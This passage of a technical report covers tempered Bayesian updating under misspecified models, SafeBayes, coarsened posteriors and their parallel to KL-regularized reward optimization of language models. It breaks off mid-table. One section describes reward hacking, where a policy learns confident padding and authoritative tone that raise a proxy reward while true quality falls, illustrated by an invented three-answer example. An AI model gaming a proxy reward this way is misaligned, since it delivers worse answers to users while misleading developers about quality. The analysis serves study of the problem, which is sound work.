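# Tempered Bayesian updating under wrong models, and whether it justifies softer optimization of imperfect rewards

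## Wrong models, imperfect rewards and the exponent in the update

Tempered Bayesian updating modifies Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood, the term that carries the evidence, to some power. A power below one gives the data less weight than the standard rule does. A statistician who doubts the model might want this because the standard rule can assign very high probability to one hypothesis even when none of the hypotheses under consideration is right.

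The same formula appears in machine learning. Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The ideal solution multiplies the starting distribution by an exponential of the reward, and the number that scales the reward in the exponent has the same position in the formula as the power on the likelihood in a tempered update. Rewards are often wrong too, so one might argue that a doubtful reward calls for weaker optimization, just as a doubtful model calls for a weaker update.

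### Learning from data when the model may be wrong

A Bayesian analysis starts from a model, which is a set of candidate distributions for the data, each labelled by a parameter θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads. The prior is a distribution over θ that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, as a function of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior:

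posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to the constant factor that makes the total probability one". To predict the next observation, the analyst averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each candidate by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

All this has a clear justification if one of the candidates produced the data. A model is misspecified when none of them did. One candidate will usually still be closest to the truth, and the standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) uses the common name for the closest candidate, the pseudo-true parameter.

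The pseudo-true parameter need not describe the data well. For example, the normal distribution closest to a set of incomes has the same mean and variance as the incomes, but it also assigns substantial probability to negative incomes. Whether that matters depends on the use. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the KL-closest distribution is often of no interest in itself, but that for ordinary linear regression with a fixed noise level it also gives the best predictions by squared error.

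For independent observations the log-likelihood is a sum, so after n of them the standard update has a likelihood ratio between two candidates of roughly exp(n × gap), where the gap is the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. With a gap of 0.001 per observation, the ratio is nearly five hundred million to one after 20,000 observations. Even when the model is wrong, the posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence as n grows. Miller and Dunson (2015) complain in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* that this happens whether or not that candidate resembles the data.

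### The exponent at work on ten tosses

The tempered posterior puts a power η, the learning rate, on the likelihood:

tempered posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

At η = 1 this is standard Bayes, and at η = 0 the data have no effect on the prior. Values in between multiply the log-likelihood by η. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give eight heads. The likelihood is about 6.9 times higher at θ = 0.8 than at θ = 0.5. Setting η = 0.5 reduces this factor to its square root, about 2.6.

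With a uniform prior, which treats every θ between 0 and 1 alike, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, θ⁸(1−θ)². A density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) is called Beta(a, b) and has mean a/(a+b), so the standard posterior is Beta(9, 3). An exponent of 1/2 turns the likelihood into θ⁴(1−θ) and the posterior into Beta(5, 2), which is also the standard posterior after four heads in five tosses.

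| η | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Equivalent data at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | none |
| 0.5 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.16 | 4 heads in 5 tosses |
| 1 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 8 heads in 10 tosses |
| 2 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 0.09 | 16 heads in 20 tosses |

So an exponent η below one reduces the effective sample size. Medical statisticians use it this way when they borrow data from an old trial to help analyse a new one. For example, Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, counts N₀ old observations with exponent η as ηN₀ observations. An exponent above one counts each toss more than once.

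The table also shows a limitation of tempering. With a flat prior, tempering changes how sure the analyst is but not the best guess, so the density peaks at θ = 0.8 in every row except the first. The effect is similar in large samples under other priors. Ray and colleagues recount that a fixed η then leaves the centre of the posterior in place and multiplies its variance by 1/η.

Two kinds of record-keeping error show what this means for wrong models. Suppose one record-keeper writes every toss down twice, so that ten entries with eight heads represent five tosses with four heads. A model that treats the entries as independent is misspecified, but its pseudo-true parameter is still the coin's real bias. The posterior is only overconfident, and η = 0.5 corrects this completely by giving Beta(5, 2), the same posterior as a correct model. Now suppose another record-keeper records each toss once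 but sometimes writes "heads" for a tail. The entries behave like independent tosses of a different coin, and the posterior converges to that coin's bias. The model fits these entries correctly, but it is a mistake to read θ as the bias of the real coin. A smaller η slows the convergence, but the posterior still approaches the wrong number. It also preserves more of the prior's influence, which helps if the prior was sensible.

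Real misspecification is seldom as simple as either case. In a regression problem that Grünwald and van Ommen constructed, the standard update predicted poorly, but an exponent of about 0.4 restored good predictions.

### Where the exponential comes from

Nothing so far explains why a power is the right way to weaken an update. One answer comes from treating the choice of a posterior as an optimization problem. Let ℓ(θ) be a loss, a number that says how badly θ does on the data. Suppose an analyst wants a distribution q over θ that has a low average loss but does not stray far from the prior p. A natural quantity to minimize is

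J(q) = E_q[ℓ] + (1/η) × KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q means the average over draws from q, and KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over those same draws. Now multiply by η and merge the two terms into one logarithm:

η J(q) = E_q[ηℓ + log(q/p)] = E_q[log(q / (p × exp(−ηℓ)))]

The expression p × exp(−ηℓ) is not yet a probability distribution, because its total, Z, need not be one. Dividing by Z gives a distribution g, and then

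η J(q) = KL(q ‖ g) − log Z

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The unique minimizer is therefore q = g, which is prior × exp(−η × loss), normalized. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) give this argument in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, with η absorbed into the loss. If the loss ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, exp(−ηℓ) is the likelihood raised to the power η, and the minimizer is the tempered posterior. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. With any other loss, the procedure is generalized Bayes, and its result is a Gibbs posterior.

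The derivation doesn't assume that the model is true, or even that there is a model. This makes it general, but it also means the result need not be a belief in the ordinary sense. The formula can describe either a belief posterior, which is what a probability model implies after conditioning on the data, or a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule that trades off loss against departure from a baseline.

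The coin example shows the difference when we calculate the probability that the next two tosses both land heads. We can average θ² over the posterior, or predict one head, update on it and predict another. At η = 1, averaging over Beta(9, 3) gives 0.577, and the step-by-step calculation gives the same answer, 3/4 × 10/13. The two must agree if they come from a single probability model. At η = 0.5, the direct average is 0.536 and the step-by-step answer is 0.524. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the product rule generally fails in this way for exponents other than one. A tempered posterior may still match a belief posterior from some other model, as it did for the double entries, but someone has to supply that model.

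### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Replacing the parameter with an action and the loss with a reward gives the setting of a trained AI system. A policy is a distribution over actions, which for a language model are the possible answers to a prompt. The developers want answers with a high true reward, meaning the value they care about. They cannot compute it, so they optimize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a model that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Raters tend to like an authoritative tone and neat formatting, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy can learn to use such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

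This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. The law is often summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms, some worse than others. If the proxy is the true value plus random noise, selecting high scorers also selects for favorable noise, so their true values tend to fall short of their scores. In the simplest case, where value and noise are normally distributed, high scorers are still better on average than the rest, and harder selection still helps. Selection can fail badly when it reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and value no longer holds. The other mechanisms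 involve interventions that break the causal link between measure and goal, or other agents who exploit the measure for their own ends.

A common precaution is to tie the policy to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this round of training. The developers maximize

E_p[r] − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ ref)

where r is the proxy reward, p the policy and ref the reference policy. This is J(q) from the previous derivation with the sign reversed, −r in place of the loss, ref in place of the prior and β in place of η. No new algebra is needed. The best policy is

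policy(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(β × r(y))

for each possible answer y. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains this result and its statistical twin from the same identity. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the optimal policy a Gibbs posterior with the reference policy as its prior, while warning that the training algorithms in use only approximate it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go further and argue that Bayesian inference is what such training really is.

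β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the policy is the reference policy, and as β grows without limit the policy puts everything on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy can produce at all. Stopping short of that limit is a kind of soft optimization. The rationale is that the proxy was fitted to answers from the reference policy or something like it, and so is most trustworthy nearby. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names the price as well: the same penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

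An invented case with three possible answers shows both sides. A plain answer has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0, and a good answer has 1 for both. A padded answer, full of confident filler, has a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1. The reference policy gives the plain, good and padded answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

| β | Plain | Good | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
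|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.83 | −0.67 |

The proxy reward rises with β throughout the table. The true reward rises until β is about 1.6 and then falls, and by β = 5 it is lower than the original model's. The turning point is the hacking threshold, the strength of proxy optimization beyond which true reward declines. It exists here because the proxy ranks the padded answer first. If that answer had been worth the 2 points it scored, raising β would never have lowered the true reward.

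### Notation

From here on, η is the power on a likelihood or the factor on a loss, and β is the factor on a reward. The higher either one is, the further the new information moves the result from its starting point. Temperature, T, is 1/η when the power applies to the likelihood alone. In much of the deep-learning literature, the power 1/T applies to both the likelihood and the prior, which gives the same posterior if the prior is flat, like the coin's, but a different one otherwise. A cold posterior has T below 1 and is sharper than the standard Bayesian posterior.

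The literature does not follow a single set of conventions, and the conflicting uses of β are the most likely to mislead. Many papers write β for the weight on the KL penalty, so a small β means strong optimization. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use β for the weight on the reward, as this report does. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η for the factor on the reward.

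| Work | Its symbol | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | α | η |
| Miller and Dunson | ζ | η |
| Reznik | a₀ | η, on the historical data only |
| Fan; Dymetman; Korbak and colleagues | β | 1/β |
| *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* | η | β |

### The question

Statisticians lower η because the model may be wrong. May one lower β because the reward may be wrong?

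The shared formula raises the question of whether tempering justifies softer optimization, but doesn't answer it. One complication is that rewards have no natural scale. For a likelihood, Bayes' rule prescribes η = 1 if the model is right, so "below one" has a definite meaning. But if every reward score is multiplied by ten, β = 0.1 gives the policy that β = 1 gave before, so advice to lower β needs a stated baseline.

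The other complication is the kind of error. Writing the tosses down twice overstated the amount of evidence, and a smaller exponent corrected that. The proxy that overrates padding ranks the wrong answer highest, just as the second record-keeper was wrong about which way the coins fell. A lower β helps in the three-answer example because the reference policy rarely pads. If it padded half the time, the average true reward would start out much lower, and no reduction in β could bring padding below half of the answers.

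## A regression in which standard Bayes fails and a smaller learning rate repairs it

In the coin example, the standard update found the pseudo-true parameter for both record-keepers. Grünwald and van Ommen constructed a regression problem in which it can fail to do so. The pseudo-true parameter in this problem is exactly what an analyst would want to find, and the prior gives it a fair amount of weight. But as the data come in, standard Bayes moves away from it and returns only much later, if at all.

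### Fifty perfect observations

A regression predicts a number Y from one or more inputs X. In the standard linear model, Y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normally distributed noise whose variance σ² does not depend on the inputs.

In the simplest version of the example, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. After heads, X is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and Y is noise with mean zero. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). Y averages zero at every X, so the right curve to fit is a flat line at zero. The model includes this line and is wrong only in using one noise variance for all X, when the real noise disappears at X = 0.

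The candidates are polynomials in X, arranged in nested models. M₀ holds the constants, M₁ adds sloping straight lines, and so on up to degree 50 in M₅₀. The best candidate is the zero line in M₀, with a noise variance half that of the noisy points. It has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution and the smallest squared error, and its variance equals its average squared error.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the points at (0, 0) easy because they lie exactly on the line the analyst hopes to find. These points severely harm the standard analysis, although one would expect them to help. With 100 points, about half of them easy, the standard posterior's average curve follows the noise up and down, though less wildly than an ordinary least-squares fit. An exponent of about 0.4 removes the problem. Discarding the easy points does too, because standard Bayes does very well on the noisy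 half alone.

### The same failure with up to a hundred inputs

The main experiments replace the powers of X with 50, and later 100, separate standard normal inputs. At the noisy points, Y is 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. At the easy points, which again make up half the data, Y and all the inputs are zero. Model M_p uses the first p inputs, so the best candidate is in M₄, with noise variance 1/40. A control experiment has no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40, which makes the model correct.

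The priors were ordinary. M_p had a prior probability proportional to 1/((p+2) × (log(p+2))²). With 50 inputs, this gave about 56% to M₀, 3% to M₄ and less than 0.1% to M₅₀, so simple models started with a large advantage. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results. The coefficients had normal priors centred on zero with variance σ², and σ² had a vague prior scaled to the true value of 1/40.

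Standard Bayes did excellently by every measure in the control experiment, with almost no difference between 50 and 100 inputs, but did badly on all of those measures when the easy points were present. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with far more than four inputs, and the squared error rose. Averaged over roughly the first 100 points, the error was about three times that of the best candidate. The posterior was also overconfident, since its prediction errors were larger than its variance implied.

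Standard Bayes eventually recovered with both 50 and 100 inputs, but it needed much more data with 100. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs it would never recover. It would then be inconsistent in the strict sense, meaning that no amount of data would lead it to the best candidate.

Lowering the exponent η removed nearly all of these problems. Grünwald and van Ommen let a procedure called SafeBayes choose η from the data, and after 100 points it settled near 0.4 on most runs. The squared error then fell from the start, the posterior soon found the four relevant inputs, and the number of irrelevant ones hardly mattered. To reach a given accuracy, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as in the control experiment, which is reasonable because half of the points carry almost no information. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the control experiment.

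### How a mixture can beat every candidate

The likelihood ratio between the best candidate and any other still grows exponentially here, but when the model is wrong this can take a long time to show. Suppose a coin model has only two candidates, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. If the real bias is 0.8, the chance that 50 tosses favour the wrong candidate is about 2 in 100,000. If the real bias is 0.6, then 0.8 is still the better candidate, but that chance rises to about 1 in 10. A regression with 50 inputs has an enormous number of poor candidates, so it is more likely that one of them is ahead at any moment.

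Bad luck in individual comparisons explains only part of the failure. The predictive distribution is also a mixture of candidates, and a mixture can be unlike anything in the model, just as averaging two bell curves with different centres does not give a bell curve. Grünwald and van Ommen use this to distinguish good misspecification from bad. Misspecification is good, or benign, if no mixture of candidates is closer to the truth than the best single candidate, and then any η below one works under weak conditions. It is bad if, over a range of sample sizes, the predictive distribution may well be far from every candidate. This can happen only if the posterior has not concentrated and is still spread over candidates that make different predictions.

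To see why the posterior would stay spread out, we need the score that Bayes' rule implicitly uses. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. For a single candidate in a linear model,

average log-loss = (average squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

At a given σ², a candidate with a lower log-loss therefore has a lower squared error. The statistician Andrew Barron showed that, even when the model is wrong, the total expected log-loss of standard Bayes over n observations exceeds that of the best candidate by at most roughly (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains this candidate. Here k is 6, so the total excess over 100 observations is at most about 14, an average of 0.14 per observation. Yet the squared error was three times too high, even though the bound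 seems to imply that it should be nearly optimal.

The formula above holds for single candidates but fails for mixtures, which resolves the difficulty. In an invented example, with units in which the best candidate has variance 1, the noisy points have variance 2. The posterior has spread over many overfitted curves, each with a noise variance of 0.1. The curves all pass through (0, 0). Elsewhere their values have a variance of 0.8 around an average that is off by 1. The mixture therefore has a variance of 0.1 at zero and 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 elsewhere.

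| Prediction | Log-loss at (0, 0) | Log-loss elsewhere | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 1.0 |
| Mixture of overfitted curves | −0.23 | 2.53 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| One overfitted curve, picked at random | −0.23 | 18.77 | 9.27 | 1.9 |

The mixture has a better log-loss than the best candidate, but its squared error is 50% larger. Although each curve in the mixture predicts very badly on its own, together they imitate noise that changes with X, which no single candidate can do. The curves agree at X = 0, so the mixture's predictions are very narrow there, which improves the log-loss on half of all outcomes. Away from zero, the curves disagree, which widens the predictions enough to limit the log-loss penalty for the mixture's errors.

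Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Log-loss corresponds to the length of a code for the data, and the mixture compresses the data further than the best candidate could. In the polynomial example, they found the same shape after 50 observations, with predictive variance far below the best candidate's at zero and only slightly below it elsewhere. In the 2017 journal version, they name hypercompression as the cause of the inconsistency.

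Someone who believed the model and the prior would assign a probability of at most e^(−K) to the mixture beating a candidate drawn from the prior by K or more units of total log-loss. In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 data points corresponded to a probability below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion.

None of this is a defect if the goal is low log-loss. For compressing data, a mixture that beats every candidate is an advantage, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes for that purpose. It does harm when the analyst wants something else, such as low squared error or a reliable estimate of it, and relies on log-loss to achieve it, much as a policy can gain proxy reward while losing true reward.

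### The SafeBayes algorithm

An exponent of 0.4 helps only if we know to choose it. The natural Bayesian method is to pick the η with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For standard Bayes, minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the total log-loss from predicting each observation from the ones before it. Grünwald and van Ommen computed the same total for tempered posteriors and found that it was lowest for values of η close to 1. This is again due to hypercompression, because the total measures the mixture's log-loss, the one measure on which the bad posterior does well.

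SafeBayes makes a small change to the score. Let f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) be the density that candidate θ gives to the i-th outcome, and let E_θ be the average over the tempered posterior from the first i−1 observations. The two scores for this outcome are

mixture: −log E_θ[f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

SafeBayes: E_θ[−log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

SafeBayes therefore uses the expected log-loss of drawing one candidate at random and predicting with it alone. In the table, this score is 9.27, compared with 1.15 for the mixture. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the SafeBayes score is never lower than the mixture's. The difference, called the mixability gap, is zero when all candidates with posterior weight give the outcome the same density, and large when they disagree about it. Hypercompression cannot make the SafeBayes score misleadingly low, because a randomly drawn candidate does no better on average than the best one.

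The full procedure is short:

1. Set up a grid of exponents. The main experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), or about 0.004.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, then score the observation by its posterior-expected log-loss.
3. Add up the scores and choose the η with the lowest total. If there is a tie, take the largest.

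Each total is a compromise between two costs. For a given η, the score of a single observation splits into

E_θ[−log f] = −(1/η) log E_θ[f^η] + gap(η)

where gap(η) is a version of the mixability gap adapted to the exponent. The total of the first term falls as η rises, since a timid update learns slowly. The gap can grow with η, since a bold update can scatter the posterior over candidates that contradict each other. In the main experiment with 50 inputs the gap rose suddenly at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes stopped just short of that point.

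The sum over all observations matters because a posterior can look perfectly concentrated at any one time. Suppose the coin in the two-candidate example is fair, so that 0.2 and 0.8 are equally bad. After 10,000 tosses, there is at least a 32% chance that the posterior odds for one over the other exceed a million billion to one. With more tosses, the odds can still reverse. Each time they return to even, the gap adds a fixed amount to the total, which grows roughly like √n. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, for an idealized class of models, that a Bayesian who trusts the model expects much slower growth, on the order of a power of log n. A large cumulative gap is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the model or the prior.

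Theory also supports the choice of η, but not for this regression. Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes converges on the best candidate if the densities that different candidates give to the same outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor. Normal distributions violate this condition. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, whereas a user would normally take the last one. Inconveniently, the chosen η depends on the order of the observations, even when that order means nothing.

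### What the usual alternatives do

Grünwald and van Ommen tested several standard model-selection methods on the same problem. AIC and BIC penalize a model for each additional parameter, and cross-validation scores it on data held out from the fit. AIC and a shortcut known as generalized cross-validation did about as badly as standard Bayes and recovered less well. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the four-input model, but leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing models that were too large. With fewer than 150 observations, none of these methods could compete with SafeBayes.

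Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by cross-validation. This worked about as well as SafeBayes when they scored the held-out points by squared error, though its estimate of its own accuracy was slightly worse. It failed badly when they scored the points by the log-loss of the mixture instead. So it is important to choose η with a score that hypercompression cannot improve, and for squared-error prediction, cross-validation with squared error is a fairly conventional way to do that.

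In the experiments with a single fixed model of 50 inputs, tempering the likelihood by η has the same effect on the average prediction as raising the coefficients' prior to the power 1/η. For that prediction, the repair is just ridge regression with a heavier penalty on large coefficients. Analysts who use standard Bayes often estimate this penalty by marginal likelihood, but when Grünwald and van Ommen tried that, it failed just as the other forms of standard Bayes had.

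In these fixed-model experiments, SafeBayes also had a lower squared error than standard Bayes even when the model was correct, because the prior variance of the coefficients was about a thousand times too large. When the true coefficients were drawn from the prior, standard Bayes was at least as good as any alternative, and SafeBayes usually chose an exponent of 1/2 or 1/4, with little loss in performance. An exponent below one can therefore improve predictions by compensating for a prior that is too wide, so when it succeeds on real data, it is harder to tell whether the model or the prior was wrong.

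### Objections to the example

Grünwald and van Ommen largely agree with the obvious objection that the analyst should model the changing noise. They expect that anyone who looked at these data would choose a better model, and they think rethinking the model is the right answer in many cases. The sharp dip in the predictive variance at zero also makes the problem easy to notice here. But they point out that people often keep a model they know to be wrong because it contains a good enough predictor, and they give logistic regression in spam filters as one example. Bayesian updating may then miss the good predictor, and the cause may be much harder to spot than a pile of points at (0, 0).

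The example is also artificial, or "evilly chosen", as the paper puts it. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore tried milder versions. When easy points made up a quarter of the data, standard Bayes still had some trouble, but less and for a shorter time. The problem also shrank, but remained, when the easy points had some noise, with a variance 25 times smaller than that of the others. Making the true coefficients ten times larger nearly eliminated the problem, and standard Bayes found the right model shortly after 50 observations. The failure seems to need weak effects, many irrelevant inputs and a strong contrast in noise.

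Changing the prior gave mixed results. With one prior recommended in the regression literature, standard Bayes did well when half the points were easy. But when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of easy points to three quarters, standard Bayes with that prior had errors 20 times larger than in the original experiment, while SafeBayes continued to work. The popular g-prior did not help. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value did help when averaging over models, which makes sense because the mixture's predictions at zero can no longer be so concentrated.

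A more technical objection is that the inconsistency has been simulated but not proved. No computer can run the case with infinitely many inputs, and existing theorems imply that standard Bayes eventually recovers whenever the number is finite. The theorems' conditions fail in the infinite case, so recovery is not guaranteed there, but that doesn't prove that standard Bayes fails. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) does prove inconsistency for a different problem, a classification task in which the posterior never settles on the best candidate even though the prior gives it positive probability. Grünwald and van Ommen describe that model as much more artificial than theirs. For someone with 100 observations and 50 inputs, the infinite case has no practical importance, and the simulations are enough to show that the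 delay in recovery is real.

Committed Bayesians might object that Bayes' rule needs no additions, and committed frequentists might object that Bayesian methods were never meant for wrong models. Grünwald and van Ommen answer both objections by pointing to the many successful uses of Bayesian methods with models that nobody believes are true.

### Later tests

De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, looked for the same failure under other priors and models. The Bayesian lasso, whose prior pushes small coefficients strongly towards zero, had avoided the failure in the original example, but it failed when they built the curves from sines and cosines. With 50 points, the standard lasso fitted the noise, while η = 0.25 gave excellent results and a predictive variance almost the same at every X. The horseshoe, a more modern prior for problems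 with many inputs, also failed. In a similar example for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, η = 0.125 clearly outperformed standard Bayes.

They also filled part of the theoretical gap. Their analysis relies on the central condition, which for log-loss requires that

E[(f_θ(Y)/f_best(Y))^η] ≤ 1

for every candidate θ, where f_best is the density of the best candidate and the average is over the true distribution. If this holds for some η, then any smaller positive exponent makes the posterior concentrate around the best candidate. De Heide and colleagues show that a suitable η exists for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, even if the noise is badly misspecified. The model must still be able to represent the average of Y correctly, extreme outcomes must be exponentially rare, and the parameters must stay within bounds.

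The normal distribution shows roughly how large the exponent can be. Suppose the model has a fixed noise variance v, the true variance is s², and a candidate's mean is off by d. The average above then equals exp(−ηd²/(2v) + η²d²s²/(2v²)), which is at most one exactly when η ≤ v/s². If the model puts the variance at 1 when it is really 4, the exponent must be at most 1/4. In the main experiment with the easy points, the best candidate's variance is half that of the noisy points, so the same calculation, with σ² held at its best value, gives a limit of 1/2. This is close to where the mixability gap suddenly rose.

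The limit can also be above one. If the model exaggerates the noise, the data are more informative than the model implies, and a larger exponent is safe. In an extreme case from De Heide and colleagues, the model allows a coin's probability of heads to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but the coin never lands heads. Every toss therefore supports 0.2, the best candidate, whereas a coin with a true probability of 0.2 would sometimes land heads. So a wrong model is not by itself a reason to go below one. De Heide and colleagues also report a logistic regression in which the model was correct but η = 3 beat η = 1, because the prior was centred far from the true coefficient.

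The improvements on real data have been small. De Heide and colleagues predicted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport in 2011 and nitrogen dioxide levels in London.

| Mean squared prediction error | Horseshoe | Standard Bayesian lasso | SafeBayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperature | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

The real-data evidence for SafeBayes is thin. It had lower error in both comparisons and chose exponents below one, but the gains over the standard lasso were small. The typical error fell from 2.48 to 2.46 degrees Celsius in Seattle and by about 2.5% in London. The results also don't show that hypercompression was the cause, since a smaller exponent also helps when a prior shrinks the coefficients too little. In an earlier trial on real data, a 2013 master's thesis that Grünwald and van Ommen cite, standard Bayes did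 slightly better on most datasets. They don't consider it a proper test because it used a hybrid of two SafeBayes variants that also did poorly on the artificial example.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested whether SafeBayes's 95% regions contain the best parameter value 95% of the time. It used a linear regression with four coefficients and noise that varied strongly with one of the inputs. In the most severe case with 400 observations, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of 0.78 on average, and its regions contained the true coefficients 84% of the time. A rule designed to achieve 95% coverage chose 0.53 and reached 95%. The squared errors of the estimated coefficients were the same to two decimals. With so few coefficients and so much data, the learning rate barely affects the estimates, so changing it could not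 produce the large gains seen in Grünwald and van Ommen's example.

Changing the exponent η cannot fix every error, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to the 2017 version. Wu and Martin give an example in which logistic regression is used to estimate the level of improvement on a medical scale at which half of patients say they feel better, but the true relation does not follow the logistic curve. In the worst case, with 400 observations, the posterior settled around the wrong value, so SafeBayes intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the right level 29% of the time. Three other rules for choosing η did slightly worse.

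## Discounting data that match the model only approximately

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, a smaller exponent helped because it stopped the posterior from scattering over bad candidates. An exponent below one can also be justified when the posterior readily concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter. Most of the reasons concern how much weight the data should get.

### Repeated and correlated observations

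The tosses written down twice in the first section needed an exponent of 1/2. If a clerk instead enters every observation four times, a model that treats the entries as independent raises the original likelihood L(θ) to L(θ)⁴. Setting η = 1/4 undoes this exactly, for any prior and sample size.

This works because every record is copied the same number of times. If the clerk enters the records of 50 people four times each and those of another 50 people once, the 250 entries represent 100 people. An exponent of 0.4 gives the correct total, but each person in the first group still counts as 1.6 people and each person in the second as 0.4. The analyst should instead divide the weight of each entry by the number of times that record was entered.

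Correlated measurements are like partial copies. Suppose a study takes m normally distributed readings per person to estimate an overall average, and any two readings from the same person have correlation ρ. If the variance is known, the correct exponent for a model that ignores the correlation is

η = 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Four perfectly correlated readings give 1/4 again, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.4.

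Ignoring dependence can make an analysis overconfident about one question and underconfident about another, in which case no single exponent is right for both. Suppose a trial measures each patient's blood pressure once on a drug and once off it, and the two readings have correlation 0.5. For the average of the two conditions, the independent model understates the variance by a factor of 1.5, so the right exponent η is 2/3. For the difference between them, which is the effect of the drug, whatever makes a patient's pressure generally high or low cancels out. The independent model therefore overstates the variance by a factor of two, and the right exponent is 2. Lowering η would further inflate a variance that is already too large.

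### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson derive a power below one from a different assumption. They suppose that idealized data follow the model exactly, but the analyst sees a slightly distorted version. Standard Bayes conditions on the two datasets being equal, which is false. Miller and Dunson condition on them being close, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

A coin shows how this leads to a power. Let x be the recorded share of heads in n tosses, and X the share in the idealized tosses. The analyst assumes that the KL divergence between the two shares is less than some tolerance R. Since R is unknown, it gets a prior too, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. (Ray and colleagues use α for the exponent itself, but here it is a number of observations.) The derivation has four steps:

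1. Under the exponential prior, R exceeds any value r with probability exp(−αr). For a given X, the data are therefore close enough with probability exp(−α × KL).
2. For nearby shares, the KL divergence is about (x − X)²/(2v), where v = θ(1 − θ). The probability in step 1 then has the shape of a normal curve in x − X with variance v/α.
3. X itself varies around θ with variance v/n. Averaging over X adds the two variances, which leaves a normal curve in x − θ with variance v/n + v/α.
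4. The standard likelihood has the same shape with variance v/n, and the power η changes this to v/(ηn). The two match when 1/(ηn) = 1/n + 1/α, so

η = α/(α + n)

Miller and Dunson extend this argument to any finite set of outcomes. Their 2015 derivation for continuous data was heuristic, but in the 2019 journal version they show that the approximation is good when n is much larger or much smaller than α.

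The data count as ηn = αn/(α + n) observations. With α = 100 and n = 10,000, the exponent η is 0.0099 and the data count as about 99 observations.

| Observations | η when α = 100 | Count as | Count as, with η fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
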